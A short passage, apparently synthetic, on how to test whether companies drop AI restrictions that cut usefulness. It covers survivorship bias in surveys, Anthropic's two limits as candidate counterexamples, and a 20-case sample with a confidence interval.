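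Surveys of restrictions that lasted can't show that companies drop restrictions because they make AI much less useful, unless the surveys also count the restrictions that the same companies dropped over the same years even though they barely reduced usefulness.

A single costly restriction that lasted can still count against the claim that every costly restriction gets dropped, however we found it. Anthropic's two limits are serious candidates if the estimate of their cost is sound and they last long enough to be a fair test.

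Showing that most restrictions that greatly reduce an AI's usefulness are later dropped would take a larger sample, but 20 cases could be enough. If researchers traced 20 such restrictions from their dates of adoption and found that two had lasted, the 95% confidence interval for the share that last would be about 1% to 32%. They could then reject the idea that half of them last.
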